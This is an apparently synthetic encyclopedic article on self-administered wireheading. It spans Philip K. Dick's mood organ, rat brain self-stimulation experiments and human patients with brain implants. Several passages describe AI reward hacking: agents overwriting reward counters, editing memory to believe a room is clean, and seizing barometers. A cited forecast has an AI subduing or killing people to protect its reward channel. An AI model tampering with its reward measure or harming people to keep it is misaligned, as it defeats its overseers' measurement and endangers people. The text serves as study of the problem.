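# Self-administered wireheading by minds able to edit their own reward systems

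## What self-administered wireheading means

Wireheading is producing the internal signal of reward directly instead of doing what the signal normally tracks. It is self-administered when the mind that chooses the change and carries it out is the same mind whose reward system changes. Drugs are the nearest everyday example, though a crude one. A mind with finer access would have something like a dial for its own mood, and Philip K. Dick described such a dial in 1968, in the opening pages of his novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

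In the novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Rick Deckard and his wife Iran live on an Earth that nuclear war has nearly emptied. Each of them owns a Penfield mood organ, a console that makes the user feel whatever state matches the number they enter. Rick routinely has the organ wake him in a cheerful mood, as Chris Beckett recounts in *The Penfield Mood Organ in Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2015). Setting 481 brings hope about the future, and 888 brings a desire to watch television whatever is on. Matt Lamkin points out in an essay for Stanford Law School that users actually experience the feelings they select, although nothing in their circumstances has called for them.

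Rick and Iran keep schedules, and quarrel about them, rather than spending the day in bliss. They are a fictional case of partial use, as opposed to collapse, in which self-stimulation crowds out nearly all of a mind's other aims and activities. It is an open question whether real minds with this kind of access would collapse, use it in part or leave it alone.

The word comes from Larry Niven, whose stories use "wireheads" for "current addicts", people who feed electricity to the pleasure centre of the brain (Larry Niven Wiki). *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) begins with the discovery of a dead man grinning in an armchair. On top of his head is a droud, a small black cylinder that serves as the addict's transformer, with a cord running to the wall socket. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the term to experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed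 a lever to send current to their own brains, though Niven took only the idea from them.

Niven also invented the tasp, which stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance. Its victims undergo wireheading, but someone else administers it. The same distinction applies to machines. *What is wireheading*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both an outside party reaching into an agent's head to raise its reward counter and an AI gaining access to its own reward function.

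### Four things a mind could edit

"Reward" covers several different parts of a mind, and an edit to one may leave the others as they were.

Felt pleasure is the most familiar. It has at least some brain mechanisms of its own. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes small brain regions where local manipulation strengthens rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes.

The reward signal is the internal quantity that reinforces behaviour, or that a learning system is trained to increase. It need not feel like anything. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt it observes. If the robot can inspect its own memory, it can find the address that holds the reward and write in the largest possible number. It could also rewrite the function that computes the reward,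 so that every state of the room scores the maximum.

In animals and people, the drive to obtain something (wanting) is separable from the pleasure of having it (liking). Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain regions concerned. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed normal liking reactions when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. People can also want something without liking it. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button for saline and a button for a very low dose of cocaine. They reported that both were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more. So heavy use of a device is weak evidence that the user enjoys it, and someone trying to build a dial for pleasure might mistakenly build one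 for craving.

Goals are a third target. Theorists usually represent them as a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes and that an agent uses to choose between actions. A chess program that ranks futures by how many games it wins in them has a utility function but may have no reward signal. For this reason, Hibbard (2013) argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that only agents with a reward signal are exactly analogous to the rat at its lever. Editing a goal amounts to wireheading when the mind picks the new goal because it is easy to satisfy. Yampolskiy's example is a machine that changes its goal so that it rewards states of the universe that would have come about anyway. Someone who comes to care about animals has also changed goals, but the change does not in itself bring them any satisfaction.

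The last target of wireheading is belief. A robot that loses reward whenever it sees a mess has a reason to close its eyes. Its designers might respond by rewarding what it believes about the room instead of what it sees, but Majha and colleagues note that a robot able to edit its memory could then install the belief that the room is clean. People cannot edit their beliefs directly. Tomasik (2014), an essayist on the ethics of suffering, observes that an animal fleeing a predator cannot decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. A person would have to change a belief indirectly, such as by joining a cult and expecting to be persuaded. A change of belief is wireheading if the mind adopts the belief because of the reward it brings, but ordinary learning if it does so because of the evidence, even when the news is welcome.

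*Defining AI wireheading*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a definition that fits all four. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. Armstrong's example is an AI tasked with raising atmospheric pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, seizes the world's barometers or builds a small pressurised dome around each one. Flooding the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a bad outcome but not wireheading, because the change is on the scale of the goal itself and involves no narrow channel. The line is not sharp, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet.

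### Why ordinary mood repair is different

Mood is, among other things, a rough measure of how life is going. Sleep, a walk or a talk with a friend raises mood because these are the kinds of things mood exists to track, and it keeps tracking them afterwards. An antidepressant acts more directly, but if a patient's low mood has stopped responding to anything, a drug that lets it respond again makes it a working measure again.

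In a 2003 report that Lamkin quotes, the US President's Council on Bioethics feared that mood-brightening drugs would keep people from responding fittingly to events. Hank Greely replied in a comment on Lamkin's essay that caffeine, alcohol and rereading *Pride and Prejudice* change moods too, and that critics need an argument for drawing the line at one point rather than another. The most defensible criterion seems to be whether the person's feelings still change with their circumstances after the intervention. That is a matter of degree, and some long-term drug use will fall in the middle.

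By this test Iran's use of the mood organ is close to the opposite of wireheading, because she edits her mood directly to make it fit the world again. One day she turned off the sound of the television and heard how empty the building was, but felt nothing, because she had just dialled a pleasant mood. The lack of reaction struck her as unhealthy, so she scheduled despair for twice a month.

### The collapse argument

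The Lebowski theorem is a joking name for the idea that a sufficiently capable mind would do nothing but stimulate itself. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on the blog kottke.org, credits it to a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function. In *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution*, Argonov (2014) predicts that some people will try permanent stimulation once the technology exists, and so lose all motive for activity. The full argument has five premises.

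1. The mind can reach the signal.
2. It values the signal itself, and not only what the signal stands for.
3. The direct route beats every other source of what it values.
4. Nothing stops it in time.
5. After the edit it will not wish to return.

The first premise is false of nearly every animal that has ever lived. Tomasik argues that this is because organisms mostly don't understand their own workings well enough to fake their rewards, and that when they stumble on a way, as with drugs, evolution will eventually favour those who find it less rewarding. The premise can also be partly true. A mind might be able to edit its wanting but not its liking, or its feelings but not its beliefs.

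Most of the dispute about machines concerns the second premise. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that sets out both sides, quotes a reply by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He imagines a chess machine whose goal is to win games and which keeps a counter of its wins. It could raise the counter directly. But if its internal model represents winning correctly, it will foresee that a version of itself busy raising the counter would win no more games, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. The essay's defender of Bach answers that this assumes too much, because a machine rewarded for the counter would have no reason to care about anything else. The defender adds that a machine that reliably grasps what its designers meant by winning should also grasp what they meant by safety, which people who worry about AI tend to deny.

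Tomasik attributes the difference to whether an agent judges an edit by its current standards or by the ones it will have afterwards. An agent that uses its current standards will usually refuse the edit, while one that uses its later standards can make any edit look perfect. Formal models of self-modifying agents depend on much the same distinction. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the premise false by designing an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable and learns a utility function from it.

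Argonov defends the premise for conscious creatures by proposing that a single physiological quantity, which he calls comfort, determines all their voluntary action. But he leaves open whether they try to maximise comfort or only to keep it from going negative. The difference matters a great deal for the collapse argument, because a creature that only avoids negative comfort would turn the dial up until it stopped suffering and then lose interest in it. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found something similar in a language model, which regularly removed a negative internal state but did not tend to give itself a positive one.

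The third premise is a comparison, so it depends on what else the mind cares about. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better than working on the task. For people, Tomasik offers a toy utility function in which a parent of two values their own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. He takes it to show why such a parent would refuse a machine that gives perfect contentment. But the result depends on how much happiness the machine adds. Suppose that plugging in reduces each child's happiness by 5 units. A machine that adds 4 units to the parent's own happiness changes the total by 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1, so the parent refuses. A machine that adds 10 changes it by +5, so the parent accepts. Caring about others protects the parent only if the pleasure available is limited, or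 if no amount of pleasure can outweigh that care.

Argonov treats the question of whether pleasure has a ceiling as the main unknown, and it is an empirical one. If pleasure depends on the concentration of something in the brain, it will saturate, but if it depends on the total amount, a larger brain could always have more pleasure. It is also unsettled how pleasurable existing methods are. Yampolskiy repeats the belief that direct brain stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible and does not fade with use, but Argonov, citing studies of human patients, reports that stimulating the supposed pleasure centres did not produce especially strong pleasure.

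Boredom is the simplest thing that could make the fourth premise false. Tomasik notes that a learner that doesn't get bored may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. A mind can also arrange in advance to leave a state. When Rick objects that a person in despair is apt to stay there rather than dial out of it, Iran answers that she has programmed the mood organ to switch her to 481 after three hours. The safeguard works because she sets it before the mood begins, and because the mood leaves her unable or unwilling to cancel it. It would be harder to plan around a setting that also changed her motives, such as number 3, which makes the user want to dial.

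The fifth premise is plausible for edits to belief. As Tomasik says, a person inside a machine that makes the world seem perfect would have no complaint to act on. The premise is much less plausible for edits that leave judgement intact, but a mind that still wishes to return may fail to do so. Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as intense urges that persist despite terrible consequences, often alongside a sincere desire to quit. So if wanting is strong enough, a mind could collapse while disapproving of its own actions, and the argument's conclusion would follow without its last premise.

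A mind that wireheads itself may remain active. If it plans ahead and cares only about its own pleasure, it has a strong reason to stay alive, and Argonov forecasts that people at maximum pleasure would work on medicine, security and energy production. The same reasoning could make a machine dangerous. Yampolskiy lists the possibility that an AI would subdue or kill people to protect its control of its reward channel.

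### Could it, would it, and would it be bad?

The collapse argument answers only the second of these questions, whether a mind *would* wirehead itself. That depends on the mind's motives and foresight, and on how the edit affects them. Whether a mind *could* wirehead itself is a matter of anatomy or engineering, and the argument assumes in its first premise that it could. Evidence on one question is easy to mistake for evidence on the other. For example, the fact that people without electrodes don't wirehead themselves doesn't show that they would refuse to if they had them.

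Whether wireheading is bad is a separate question from what it is, but some definitions already imply an answer. LessWrong's *Wireheading* page defines the broader sense of the term as a counterfeit good feeling that fails to realise what we value. The definition in terms of signals leaves the question open. Yampolskiy reports the common objection that wireheads consume without contributing, which he says would no longer apply if machines could supply unlimited wealth. Another objection is that a civilisation of blissful wireheads would have no art, love or science, but this is persuasive only to someone who thinks these things are worth having apart from how they feel.

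The mind's own opinion of wireheading may depend on whether it is asked before or after. Tomasik's parent rejects the machine beforehand because the children would lose a parent, but once inside would believe that the children were perfectly happy. The later opinion rests on a false belief that the machine produced, which is a good reason to discount it. If an edit raised only the parent's mood and left every belief true, the later opinion would be harder to dismiss.

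## Rats that could stimulate their own brains

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was testing a rat with an electrode in its brain. He used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last burst. This was surprising because rats in earlier tests had tended to avoid such places. Those tests had targeted the reticular formation, a brainstem network that controls arousal. Olds had aimed for it too, but his electrode missed and ended up near the front of the brain, as Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward*.

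Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats operate the switch themselves. For *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner put electrodes in various parts of the brains of 15 male rats and placed each rat in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to the electrode. On each of two to four days a rat had three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off. The researchers divided this time into 30-second intervals and counted the share of intervals in which the rat responded at least once. The results by site, from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, were:

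| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
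| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The current clearly rewarded the rats with electrodes in the septal area, which lies near the midline towards the front of the brain. At several other sites it made little difference. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, pressed only when the current was off, so it probably punished them.

A rat could score 100% by pressing once every half minute, so a score of 92% doesn't necessarily mean frantic pressing. In a 1956 article excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, Olds described a rat that pressed about once every five seconds. When he turned the current off, it pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

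### How hard the rats worked

Later experiments produced much higher rates. In the apparatus that Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat that got no reward pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening it could look out of. After that it pressed about five times an hour or fewer. With an electrode towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and other drives, rats often reached 5,000 presses an hour. The highest rates, around 7,000, came from the tegmentum in the midbrain. Rates were 400 to 1,100 at the front of the hypothalamus and about 200 in the foremost part of the forebrain. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 points and avoided stimulation at 11, while the other 29 had no motivational effect.

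The apparatus partly explains the high press rate. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal before it could get more. Even 5,000 presses in an hour delivered less than 42 minutes of stimulation. The press rate therefore depends on how long each stimulation lasts as well as on how much the rat wants it.

Olds wondered whether the pressing was just a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, so he made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They had not yet received any stimulation on those three mornings, so they must have been heading for something they remembered. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at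 a lever on the other side. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive was sometimes at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

How long the drive to press lasted depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes did not keep this up. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. A researcher who had worked only with forebrain electrodes might have concluded that animals soon have enough of artificial reward.

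Most of these rats could decide only when to press, but Stein and Ray let two rats control the strength of the current as well, in an experiment summarised in Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*. Each rat had two levers that delivered a brief burst of current. One also raised the strength of the current slightly, and the other lowered it. In sessions of four and six hours, each rat switched levers now and then and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds rather than turning it up to the maximum. This may not mean that they had enough reward. A stronger current spreads further from the electrode, and Olds found that in the middle of the hypothalamus it can reach neighbouring areas where stimulation is punishing. The rats may have been avoiding this side effect, which a more precise device would not have.

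### Do rats press until they die?

Olds and Milner's rats ate normally outside the box, and none of them starved. The researchers killed them all at the end to check where the electrodes had been. But in the popular version of these experiments, a rat with a lever stimulates itself until it starves. A French teaching page from ENS de Lyon, for example, says that the rat stimulates itself without stopping and no longer takes the time to eat.

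The claim has a basis in a later experiment. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a limited session each day in which they could press for food or for stimulation. Ten of the rats had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Six of them all but ignored the food, spent most of the session stimulating themselves and starved, according to the abstract quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange. The other four kept their weight up, as did every rat in a comparison group with septal electrodes. The researchers examined the brains and found that the starving rats' electrodes lay largely within the bundle, while the four survivors' electrodes were further to the side.

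In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (1964), Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer let rats stimulate their own brains at any time of day or night for weeks, with food and water always available. The rats stimulated themselves heavily, but they also ate, drank and slept, and they did not starve.

The most likely reason for the difference is how much of its stimulation time a rat had to give up to eat. If a rat has only one hour a day in which it can either eat or stimulate itself, every minute it spends eating leaves less time for stimulation that day, and if it keeps choosing stimulation it starves. A rat with access all day can spend two hours eating and still have 22 left. It also gets hungrier the longer it puts off eating, and food is there when it is finally hungry enough to stop and eat. The two experiments differed in other ways too, including the exact placement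 of the electrodes, so they don't isolate the schedule as the cause.

Rats can also starve themselves for activities that don't involve electrodes. In the 1950s and early 1960s, experimenters gave hungry rats a running wheel and restricted their meals, and a surprisingly large proportion died, according to a passage quoted in the same Skeptics Stack Exchange discussion. Few people would conclude from this that running is the greatest pleasure a rat can have. The discussion also quotes a 1985 study by Bozarth and Wise that gave rats unlimited access to intravenous heroin or cocaine for 30 days. Of the rats taking heroin, 36% died, compared with 90% of those taking cocaine. These results are much closer to the popular story, but cocaine is toxic, so the deaths don't show what an equally attractive but harmless reward would do.

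The evidence supports only the claim that some rats with an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle will starve if they can eat only during a short daily session in which they can also stimulate themselves.

### Stimulation as one good among others

Peter Shizgal, a neuroscientist at Concordia University, and his colleagues compared stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle with natural rewards by offering rats both. The rats would give up either sugar solution or stimulation to get the other, depending on how strong each was, so stimulation was not always the preferred reward. The two together were also worth more to the rats than either alone. Both findings also held for salty solutions. These results suggest that at some point the rat's brain converts current and sugar into a common measure of value.

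In 1991, Green and Rachlin tested how readily rats would replace one reward with another. Shizgal says stimulation of this bundle was as good an economic substitute for food and water as food and water are for themselves. This helps explain the starving rats, which could choose stimulation in place of food even though it did not nourish them. Normally, nutrients build up in the gut and make further eating less rewarding. Shizgal and a colleague found that this feedback reduces the reward of sugar more than that of stimulation. Stimulation also adds no nutrients to the gut, which may be why some rats never seem to get enough of it.

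How much a rat will work for a burst of current also depends on the state of its body. At some sites, rats press more when they are hungry. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that every rat that ate when the experimenters stimulated it also stimulated itself at a high rate. At other sites, sex hormones affect pressing. Olds describes a castrated rat with an electrode in its caudate nucleus. The rat worked for a current of 15 microamperes when it had plenty of testosterone, but would not work even for 55 when its testosterone was low. Across 16 animals, the sites where testosterone raised the rate of pressing tended to be those where hunger lowered it. At least at some sites, then, an electrode seems to tap into the reward for something in particular, and the rat's needs still affect how much it wants that reward.

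In Shizgal's model of the decision to press, the brain adds up the nerve impulses that a burst of current causes within a short window of time and converts the total into a subjective intensity. It then estimates the payoff of pressing from that intensity, the work required and the probability of the reward. Simmons and Gallistel found that the intensity levels off as the current gets stronger or its pulses more frequent. Reward value therefore has a ceiling for a rat with a fixed electrode. Argonov treated whether pleasure has a ceiling as the main unknown about permanent stimulation, but the rat result does not settle how high the ceiling would be for a rebuilt brain, or whether reward value is the same thing as pleasure.

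If stimulation is one reward among others, how much of it an animal takes should depend on how hard the animal must work for it and what else is available. Researchers have tested this more fully with drugs. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) covers experiments in which rats chose between cocaine or heroin and rewards such as saccharin or the company of another rat. Their choices often followed ordinary economic principles, for example by changing with the work required and the availability of substitutes, though some results still need another explanation.

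### Wanting without liking

None of this shows that the rats enjoyed the current, because a rat could use a common scale of value to choose what to do next without feeling anything. People who see a rat at the lever still usually assume that it feels good, and Olds called his 1956 article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain".

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, used facial expressions to measure pleasure because they needed a measure that did not depend on how hard an animal works. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can put a drop of liquid into a rat's mouth and watch its face, so the rat doesn't have to seek out anything.

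Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, did not make rats lick their lips less at sugar. This was evidence against the view, held by most researchers at the time, that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. The rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine also kept their normal reactions. Robinson and Berridge report that these rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste they had previously liked, and that a drug that acted on something other than dopamine could make them like another taste more. So their facial reactions still changed when their liking changed. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them like it more.

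Berridge and Robinson, quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, describe the brain systems behind wanting as "large and robust" and those behind liking, or pleasure, as "smaller and fragile". An electrode placed more or less at random is therefore more likely to affect wanting than liking. The best-established liking sites are in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the forebrain. A tiny injection of an opioid drug at these sites can strengthen a rat's facial reactions to sweetness.

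The most direct test of whether rats enjoy the stimulation is to stimulate a site they will work for and watch their faces and eating. Experimenters who did this found that the current did not strengthen the behaviour that goes with liking a food, and may have weakened it. Berridge and Robinson take this as evidence that the stimulation produces wanting. Roy Wise, who long argued that dopamine matters for pleasure, disputes that interpretation. In his theory, rewards put an animal into a state of motivational arousal that is normally, but not necessarily, accompanied by pleasure. On either view, though, a rat could press the lever without enjoying it.

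A theory from machine learning shows how this might happen. In its simplest form, a learner keeps an estimate *V* of how valuable an action is. After each outcome it compares the reward *r* with the estimate and corrects the estimate by a fraction *α* of the error:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

With ordinary food, the error shrinks as *V* approaches *r*, and learning stops. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles this error. If the electrode triggers the error signal directly, at a fixed size *d*, without delivering any reward, each press adds *αd* to *V*, however high *V* already is. The lever seems more and more valuable, although nothing good has followed from pressing it. Shizgal describes the rat, on this account, as "the victim of a hallucination of value".

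Experienced rats consistently choose stronger stimulation over weaker, which is a problem for the theory. If every press pushes the estimate up, even weak stimulation should eventually push it as high as the brain can represent, and the rats should no longer care how strong the current is. Shizgal suggests that a signal carrying the brain's prediction could gradually cancel the current's effect, because current in the medial forebrain bundle mostly reaches the dopamine neurons through other cells. Light that activates the dopamine neurons directly, in genetically modified animals, should be much harder to cancel, so it would be a good test of the theory. Rats work vigorously for such light, but in two studies mice worked for it only at low rates.

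There are strong reasons not to infer pleasure from the rats' lever pressing, but these don't show that the rats felt none. Some patients in early studies who could stimulate similar sites in their own brains described pleasure, though researchers dispute what those reports mean. The evidence from rats is compatible with intense enjoyment, mild enjoyment or none.

### How far the rats support the collapse argument

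The collapse argument depends on a mind being able to reach its reward signal. The rats could do so only because experimenters had implanted electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle. They could stimulate only one part of the brain, and in most experiments they could not change the strength of the stimulation, so they are a poor model for a mind that can choose which part of itself to edit.

The premise that the animal values the signal itself has better support. Rats ran mazes and crossed electrified grids for a burst of current that brought them no food, water or mate. But a rat presumably doesn't know what its reward system is for. Omohundro's chess machine refuses to raise its own counter because it understands that the counter is supposed to track wins, so the rat experiments can't show whether a machine with that understanding would keep refusing.

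Whether rats chose stimulation over food depended on the circumstances. Six rats with well-placed electrodes kept choosing stimulation, even as they starved, when they had only a short session for both. Rats with septal electrodes on the same schedule did not, nor did rats that had food and stimulation available all day. The six rats' behavior doesn't show that a rat values stimulation more than its life, because a rat choosing between two levers is unlikely to foresee that it will starve. A mind that could foresee starvation would have a reason to stop and eat, even if all it wanted was to keep stimulating itself.

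The rats eventually stopped stimulating themselves because of hunger, fatigue or, at forebrain sites, something that looked like satiation. All of these came from parts of the animal that the electrode did not affect. A rat that could also turn off its hunger would lose the main reason Valenstein and Beer's animals went back to their food.

The experiments provide the least evidence about whether an animal would want to go back to living without the stimulation. One rat gave up easily, falling asleep after seven presses that had no effect, but Olds had turned off the current. The rats could not disable the lever permanently or limit in advance how long it would work.

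## Patients who controlled their own brain stimulators

Since the 1950s, doctors have put electrodes in the brains of people with severe illnesses, and some of these patients have controlled the stimulation themselves. Unlike rats, they can describe what it feels like. Most of the reports cover only one or two patients, and all the patients were ill before they got the device.

### Robert Heath's patients

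Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and was stimulating patients' brains by 1950. He suspected that the central problem in schizophrenia was an inability to feel pleasure, and he hoped to supply pleasure by stimulating the septal region, where Olds and Milner's rats later had their highest self-stimulation scores. In 1952 he announced that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group. Two patients had died of brain abscesses after the operation, according to a New York Review of Books review of *The Pleasure Shock*, Lone Frank's book about Heath.

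At first the doctors controlled the current, but by the early 1960s Heath was letting some patients control it themselves. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes one such experiment, which Bishop, Elder and Heath published in *Science* in 1963. The subject was a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia who had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area, the caudate nucleus and the amygdala. He had a lever and a button, each connected to one electrode. The researchers kept changing which electrodes were connected and how much current they delivered.

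Koivuniemi and Otto classify the experiment as mind control, because the researchers set out to change the man's behaviour and never state that he consented. The experiment is also a poor example of self-administered wireheading, because other people decided what happened when he chose to press.

Heath published a second paper that year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, about two patients. He concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado, a brain-implant researcher, describes probably the same two patients in a passage reproduced in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. One was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small stimulator that counted how often he used each of several electrodes. He most often used one in the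 septal region. Stimulation there made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

The counter could not record why he pressed. He may have pressed for the good feeling, for the orgasm it seemed to be leading to, or just to stay awake, which would be closer to taking medicine than to wireheading.

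Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. Heath stimulated his brain to try to change his sexual orientation. B-19 had epilepsy and a long history of drug use, and he told Heath that he thought about suicide every day. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*.

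For limited periods, Heath gave B-19 a push-button device that could stimulate several regions of his brain. B-19 mostly chose the septal region, which he stimulated 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times in three sessions of about three hours each. The highest count averages about one press every seven seconds. Some retellings give 1,500 presses an hour, which is about three times the actual rate. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal, and he protested each time Heath took the device away.

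In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe how they then used these responses to try to produce heterosexual behaviour. A heterosexual pornographic film had repelled B-19, but it aroused him after a period of stimulation. Heath then hired a 21-year-old woman to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while instruments recorded his brain activity. Heath maintained that B-19 remained heterosexual afterwards and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but Scientific American notes that a later review casts doubt on this. Even the immediate result is weak evidence about his orientation because, as the psychiatrist Gregory Berns pointed out, someone receiving septal stimulation could probably have sex with anything.

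This experiment is now notorious as an episode in the history of conversion therapy. Baumeister (2000) records in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that nearly all published accounts of the Tulane programme had been favourable for almost twenty years. Sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Protesters gathered outside a conference that Heath attended in 1972, and a Senate subcommittee summoned him the next year. Elliot Valenstein, who had shown that rats with constant access to stimulation don't starve, accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

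The press counts are probably the most trustworthy part of the record, because they needed little interpretation. B-19's descriptions of pleasure are weaker evidence, since he was in custody and depended on Heath, the experimenter who wrote them down. Heath took the device back after each session, so nobody knows what B-19 would have done with it over a month.

"People don't self-stimulate constantly -- as long as they're feeling good", Heath told two journalists, in a remark that Jessica Taylor quotes in a 2012 student essay. He said stimulation has a big effect only when people are depressed. Taylor infers that people without depression are satisfied with a moderate amount. If so, people would resemble the creature that turns the dial up until it stops suffering and then loses interest. But Heath's patients had schizophrenia, epilepsy, narcolepsy or chronic pain, among other illnesses,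 so his remark is at best a guess about how healthy people would behave.

### Compulsive use of a pain implant

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes the clearest case of collapse in a person, a 48-year-old woman. She had been in chronic pain for more than a decade and had a history of alcohol abuse, according to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. The pain came from a herniated disc, and drugs, acupuncture and several operations had failed to relieve it. According to Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, surgeons put an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensations, in about 1979. It relieved the pain for six months and then stopped working. About four years later, they implanted a second electrode in another part of the thalamus.

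Soon after the second operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. The sensations were strongest when she left the stimulator on at 75% of its maximum and added frequent short bursts at full strength, but they never led to orgasm. The pain came back after a few months and she kept using the device, so pain relief can't explain most of her later use.

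At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. Her heart sometimes raced abnormally during stimulation, and she often tampered with the device to increase its current. In the last two years covered by the report, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else.

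Her cognitive abilities seem to have declined too. Chemical Mind reports that her IQ was 99 both before and after the second implant, and 11 points lower when Portenoy's team tested her about three years later. Her memory score fell from about 96 to 64, though it rose to 73 while the current was on. The stimulation may have caused the decline, but she had also spent those years in pain and largely inactive, and had been taking methadone. With a single patient, there is no way to tell these causes apart.

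She did not consistently approve of what she was doing. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Iran Deckard's timer ended her despair because nothing in that mood made her cancel it. This woman relied on relatives who could be talked into returning the device, and she asked for it when she wanted it most. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) notes that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's standard example of someone who lacks autonomy is the unwilling addict. Such an addict takes a drug while wishing not to act on the desire for it. The woman was in that position at least when she asked her family to limit her access.

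The patient sometimes wished to return, but she collapsed anyway. Her case bears on the collapse argument, whose last premise is that a mind will not wish to return after the edit.

It is less clear how much she enjoyed the stimulation. The case report calls her response pleasurable. Chemical Mind says she described it as a "pleasant discomfort" and concludes that it can't have been pleasure at all, which goes too far given the case report's wording. Kent Berridge is more careful in an email quoted in the same article: "No one would sign up for such an electrode if advertised by her description". He sees a large gap between her mild pleasure and her strong desire to repeat the stimulation.

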